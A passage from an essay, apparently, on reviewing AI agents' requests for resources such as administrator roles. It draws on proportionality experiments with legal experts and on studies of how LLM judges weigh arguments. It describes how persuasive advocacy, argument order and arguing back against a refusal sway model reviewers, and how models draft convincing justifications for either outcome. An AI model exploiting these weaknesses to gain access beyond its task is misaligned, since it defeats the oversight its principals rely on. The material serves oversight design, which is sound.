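| An administrator role with no end date | Control over the agent with the success of the task | Only for the part that somebody can price as a security risk |

The objection has almost no force for the company card, since the money calculation settled that case without any doubtful comparison. Control is harder to weigh because losing it also affects later decisions. A principal who cannot easily stop an agent is less likely to correct the next mistake, whatever it is, and that loss cannot be measured from a list of known incidents.

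Still, some of the difficulty with control comes from ignorance. Companies put a price on part of this harm when they buy insurance against security breaches, and better records could reduce the doubt that left the money calculation for D undecided. But a principal could not learn from those records how much it should mind having an agent that it cannot readily stop.

### Experts weighing the same facts

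If gains and harms could not be compared at all, experts' decisions would have little to do with the size of either. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), an experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested this on 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law and half working in the public or private sector. Each expert judged whether a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza was proportionate, reading one of sixteen versions that combined four goals with four levels of risk to other people. Each row of the table compares a version with the one just before it on the same scale.

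| Change in the plan | Change in the chance of a "proportionate" verdict |
|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 points |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 points (easily chance) |
| The targets are senior figures | +7.6 points (could be chance) |
| Capture is not possible | +13.6 points (borderline) |
| The car is outside the city | +23.7 points |
| The targets ride a motorcycle instead of a car | +1.9 points (easily chance) |

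Overall, both sets of facts influenced the experts in the direction the doctrine requires. But the experts hardly reacted to how much harm the plan would prevent. The researchers say the wording or the sample size may explain this. If the pattern is real, reviewers of agents' requests may also notice what kind of gain an agent promises but overlook its size.

Political views mattered about as much as the facts. With everything else held constant, the chance of a "proportionate" verdict was 90.9% for hawks on the Arab-Israeli conflict, 78.1% for centrists and 52.1% for doves. The gap of about 39 points between hawks and doves is as large as the gap between the riskiest and safest versions of the plan. The researchers could assign plans at random but not political views, so the link between politics and verdicts is a correlation.

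The facts moved hawks and doves by similar amounts. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* takes this as a sign that incommensurability is less serious in practice than critics fear, which is a reasonable but limited inference. The two groups seem to have traded harm against gain at much the same rate but disagreed about how good a plan had to be before they would accept it. This is encouraging for organisations, because a principal can set a threshold for its reviewers more easily than it can teach them what to count. With 331 people, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in the rates.

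The same people also answered a question for each stage of the test. Requiring a yes to all four cut approval by at least 24 points compared with the balancing question alone. (The article gives inconsistent figures for the exact drop.) This requirement did not make the verdicts depend more on the facts or less on politics, and if anything politics mattered slightly more. So the staged test made these experts stricter without making them more consistent. Because everyone answered all the questions, the study cannot show what people would have decided if asked only the balancing question.

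People seem to agree less when they have to name a quantity. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) studied the rule in the law of war against excessive civilian harm. The researchers asked 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. The academics and officers understood the principle and responded to the relevant facts, which the laypeople did not do well. But neither group of experts agreed closely enough for the researchers to call the rule reliable.

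According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Americans and non-Americans differed widely, among both academics and officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Institute that the team had hoped experts would supply a number that, multiplied by military value, would give the permitted casualties, "but they couldn't".

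A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Institute, would instead judge an army on the process it follows before an attack and on how it investigates afterwards. His approach suits agents quite well, since an organisation can check whether an agent looked in the job queue even if its managers never agree on how much delay is too much.

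The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because people who give the same yes-or-no verdict on a plan can still disagree widely when asked for a number. Managers who all refuse to grant a permanent administrator role, for example, might give very different answers if asked how many days of the role a twelve-point gain was worth.

Experiments have also tested for framing effects, where describing the same facts in different words changes the answer. For *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (2022, revised 2025), van Aaken and Sarel gave differently framed cases to administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects. The judges hardly responded to the framing when they applied the proportionality test, which van Aaken and Sarel attribute to training and experience. The judges did show other behavioural effects in decisions unrelated to proportionality. Expertise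 may therefore protect a reviewer against a cleverly worded request, but it would not make two reviewers agree, since the experts in the war study disagreed.

### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

A language model can review every request under the same instructions, which might remove the disagreement between people. The best recent test of how a model weighs interests is *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), which uses 30 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that newer ones have since overtaken, received the facts of each case and the precedents the Court had cited. It had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court found a violation.

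The Court usually applies four steps: interference, lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity. The necessity step also covers suitability and balancing. Three senior law students and three other AI models compared the model's assessments with the Court's in 22 of the cases. The table shows results for three prompts.

| Prompt | Steps present | Thoroughness, students (1–5) | Thoroughness, AI graders (1–5) | Correct predictions |
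|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on the steps | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Steps written out by a legal expert | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps the model drew from the Court's own guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |
| Always answering "violation" | – | – | – | 77% |

GPT-5.4 can clearly reproduce the form of the test. Without guidance, it most often left out the lawfulness step, in roughly one case in ten. Lawfulness is the step closest to authorisation, so this omission is worth watching for in agents. The students found the most serious shortcomings in the last step under every prompt.

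*Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) illustrates the difference. A prison withheld 61 pages of internet printouts that a prisoner's wife had sent him, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises and course material. The Court accepted the restriction because checking large amounts of printed matter for hidden messages would be too burdensome for staff. Two of GPT-5.4's assessments received 2 out of 5 for the last step because they missed this practical point, which Raina and colleagues describe as tacit knowledge about prison security. A model reviewing an agent's request could similarly overlook how long it takes an administrator to find and close forgotten roles.

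On 22 cases, 77% is 17 correct answers and 82% is 18, so the prompts differ by a single case, and a real improvement of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The expert prompt, as printed in the paper, reverses the rule by telling the model to predict a violation if the restriction can be defended as necessary, so it is a poor test of whether expert guidance improves predictions. The prompt based on the Court's guide states the rule correctly and raised the students' ratings, but it still did no better than always answering "violation".

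Across all the rated assessments, thoroughness had almost no relation to accuracy. The average thoroughness rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. A supervisor reading an agent's form therefore has little reason to expect a better decision when the justification is fuller.

### How far arguments move a model

An agent's request for more resources is an argument from an interested party. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much an advocate's skill affects a model acting as judge. The test cases were fifteen appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, and none was chosen because it involved proportionality. Four AI models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then decided the cases after reading one argument for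 each side, with the two arguments written by different models.

Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time before a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Some of this sensitivity to argument is proper, since, as Suttle and Lillis say, a judge who never responds to a good argument is not giving anyone a hearing. A result that depends on who speaks first is harder to excuse. When they reran some of the trials with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed, the verdict changed in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Gemini's rate is close to its ordinary variation between runs. GPT-5 nano looked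 like one of the hardest judges to persuade, apparently because it was choosing almost at random.

Another part of the experiment is closer to practice, where usually nobody argues against an agent's request. The models first decided a case without arguments and then read an argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% to 18% of trials when it saw the argument in a fresh prompt, and in 55% to 66% when the prompt also included its earlier answer, with the argument as a reply. GPT-5.1 changed its decision in under a fifth of trials in both setups, while several smaller models changed theirs in most trials.

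A reviewing program should decide each request in a new session and should not let an agent argue with a refusal in the same conversation. Newer models may be less likely to give in to such arguments, but this safeguard takes little effort. The program could also limit the number of reasons an agent may give, because some AI judges, such as the Qwen models, tended to favour the side that made more points.

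Human judgment is also an unreliable standard. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments for the same side agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs, slightly more than the 90 expected by chance.

### The same test for opposite results

In the European Union, people who disagree with a platform's decision to remove a post or leave it up can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body. Gradoni and Magnini built a system, described in *You Are Orthos*, to help the people who decide these disputes. For each case, Orthos drafts two rulings from the same facts, one for the user and one for the platform. Each ruling goes through all four stages of the proportionality test, and a person then chooses between them.

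In an early trial, ChatGPT-5 misapplied the test. The platform wins only if its removal of a post passes every stage, and otherwise the user wins. The chatbot's draft for the user found that the removal failed at suitability and then, as instructed, went through the remaining stages hypothetically. It did the same in its draft for the platform, where a failed stage should have ended the platform's case. An agent that made this mistake could record a failure at necessity and still approve its own request.

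Gradoni and Magnini then ran GPT-5.2 with more detailed instructions on 45 real disputes, and it avoided the error throughout. One of the two researchers scored the drafts from 1 to 5. Use of the proportionality test averaged 3.84 in rulings for users and 3.76 in rulings for platforms. The pairs averaged 4.22 for whether a human adjudicator might plausibly reach those decisions. These scores are weak evidence of quality because the scorer helped build the system. Even so, the drafts show that a model can write a respectable four-stage justification for either result in most contested cases. A reviewer who receives only the justification for an acquisition therefore learns little from how well it reads.

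Some drafts reached their result by adjusting the standard. For example, in a dispute over a LinkedIn post, the platform's draft passed the necessity stage by requiring only that a removal be "a reasonably necessary one in the circumstances". Fixing a sufficiency threshold in advance would leave a model less room to do this.

In an easy case, by contrast, a platform had removed a photograph of the user, which had no text or symbols, under its policy on violence and dangerous organisations. The system found almost nothing to say for the platform, and its draft for that side was strained. This suggests that paired drafts could help in reviewing acquisitions. The same model could write the case for granting a request and the case for refusing it, so that neither side had a better writer. A program could decide the request if one draft was hopeless, but a person should decide if both were plausible.

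Weighing is weakest when information is missing. In one case, Orthos treated a joke about the activist Charlie Kirk as an insult to a living man because the file did not mention his death. Two drafts based on the same incomplete file will both be wrong. If an agent writes the file, it also chooses what to leave out.

### Consistent and still wrong

Earlier studies of GPT-4-era models showed that machines and judges can differ systematically. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran repeated with GPT-4o an experiment previously run on American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Whether GPT-4o judged better depends on one's view of a judge's role.

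Raina and colleagues give the same warning about newer models. The three AI graders agreed with each other on thoroughness much more than the law students did, scoring 0.41 against the students' 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each AI grader's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders' consistency reflects a pattern that models share, not human judgment. They add that the models overrate the necessity step, which the students thought weakest.

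The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the average of three students' ratings is a noisy benchmark. The students gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5 and were within a point of each other 87% of the time, so their ratings did little to separate better assessments from worse ones. By a rough calculation, even a grader who knew the true quality of every assessment would correlate with the students' average at no more than about 0.5, so GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks better than it first appears. The evidence that the models are wrong is therefore weaker than the evidence that they agree with each other.

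The risk from shared errors does not depend on those figures. Suppose five managers each judge a request correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one model with the same individual accuracy, which always agree, will be right only 70% of the time, though their unanimous vote looks more reassuring. Human reviewers share errors too, as the hawks and doves did, but a company can more easily put people with different outlooks on a panel than find models whose training differs in the right ways. However, a systematic error can be easier to correct. If a model always undervalues other teams' delays by about half, the principal can double its estimates, whereas nobody can correct a panel whose members err in different directions from week to week.

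Calling any of these decisions wrong assumes there is a right answer, and there may be none when the options are on a par. Even then, inconsistency can show that a reviewer made a mistake. Approving a role for a month after refusing the same role for a day is a mistake on any theory of value, and so is changing the verdict because the request arrived in a different order or was better written. Some requests also have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. For example, an agent should not get access to every customer record when that would save only one minute of computing. A reviewer has no excuse for getting such cases wrong.

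### An experiment on acquisitions

The design of the targeted-killing study would transfer well. Researchers could write sixteen requests for each of 25 real tasks, combining four gains in the chance of success (2, 6, 12 and 20 percentage points) with four lengths for an administrator role (an hour, until the deadline, a month, or until somebody revokes it). For each task, a longer role or a smaller gain should never make approval more likely. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* used a similar rule to decide whether its experts' verdicts fitted the doctrine at all. Each set of sixteen requests contains 24 pairs that differ by one step, so the 25 tasks would give 600 comparisons for checking whether a reviewer follows the rule.

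Human reviewers should see only one version of each task, since anyone who saw all sixteen would notice the pattern. Models can decide each version in a fresh session. Half the requests should be in plain language, and a strong model should write the other half to be as persuasive as possible without changing the facts. Some reviewers would work through all four stages, and others would only weigh the gain against the harm. The 2016 experiment could not separate these two approaches.

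The researchers would also need something to compare the answers with. Before anyone sees a request, they could ask each task's principal and the people who run the affected systems to name, separately, the longest role they would accept for each gain. Given the war study, their answers will probably vary. The spread would show how much a reviewer could disagree with any one owner while staying within the range of reasonable opinion. At the usual standards of evidence, it would take about 200 requests per reviewer to tell one who matches the agreed limits 80% of the time from one who matches them 90% of the time.

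A model might rank requests in the expected order and ignore how they are written, but approve roles for twice as long as the owners would. The principal could correct that by changing the limit. If the model's approvals hardly depended on how long the role lasted, changing the limit would not help, and the organisation should not use the model to weigh costs against benefits. If approvals rose sharply when a stronger model had written the request, the most capable agents would get the most resources, regardless of what their tasks were worth.
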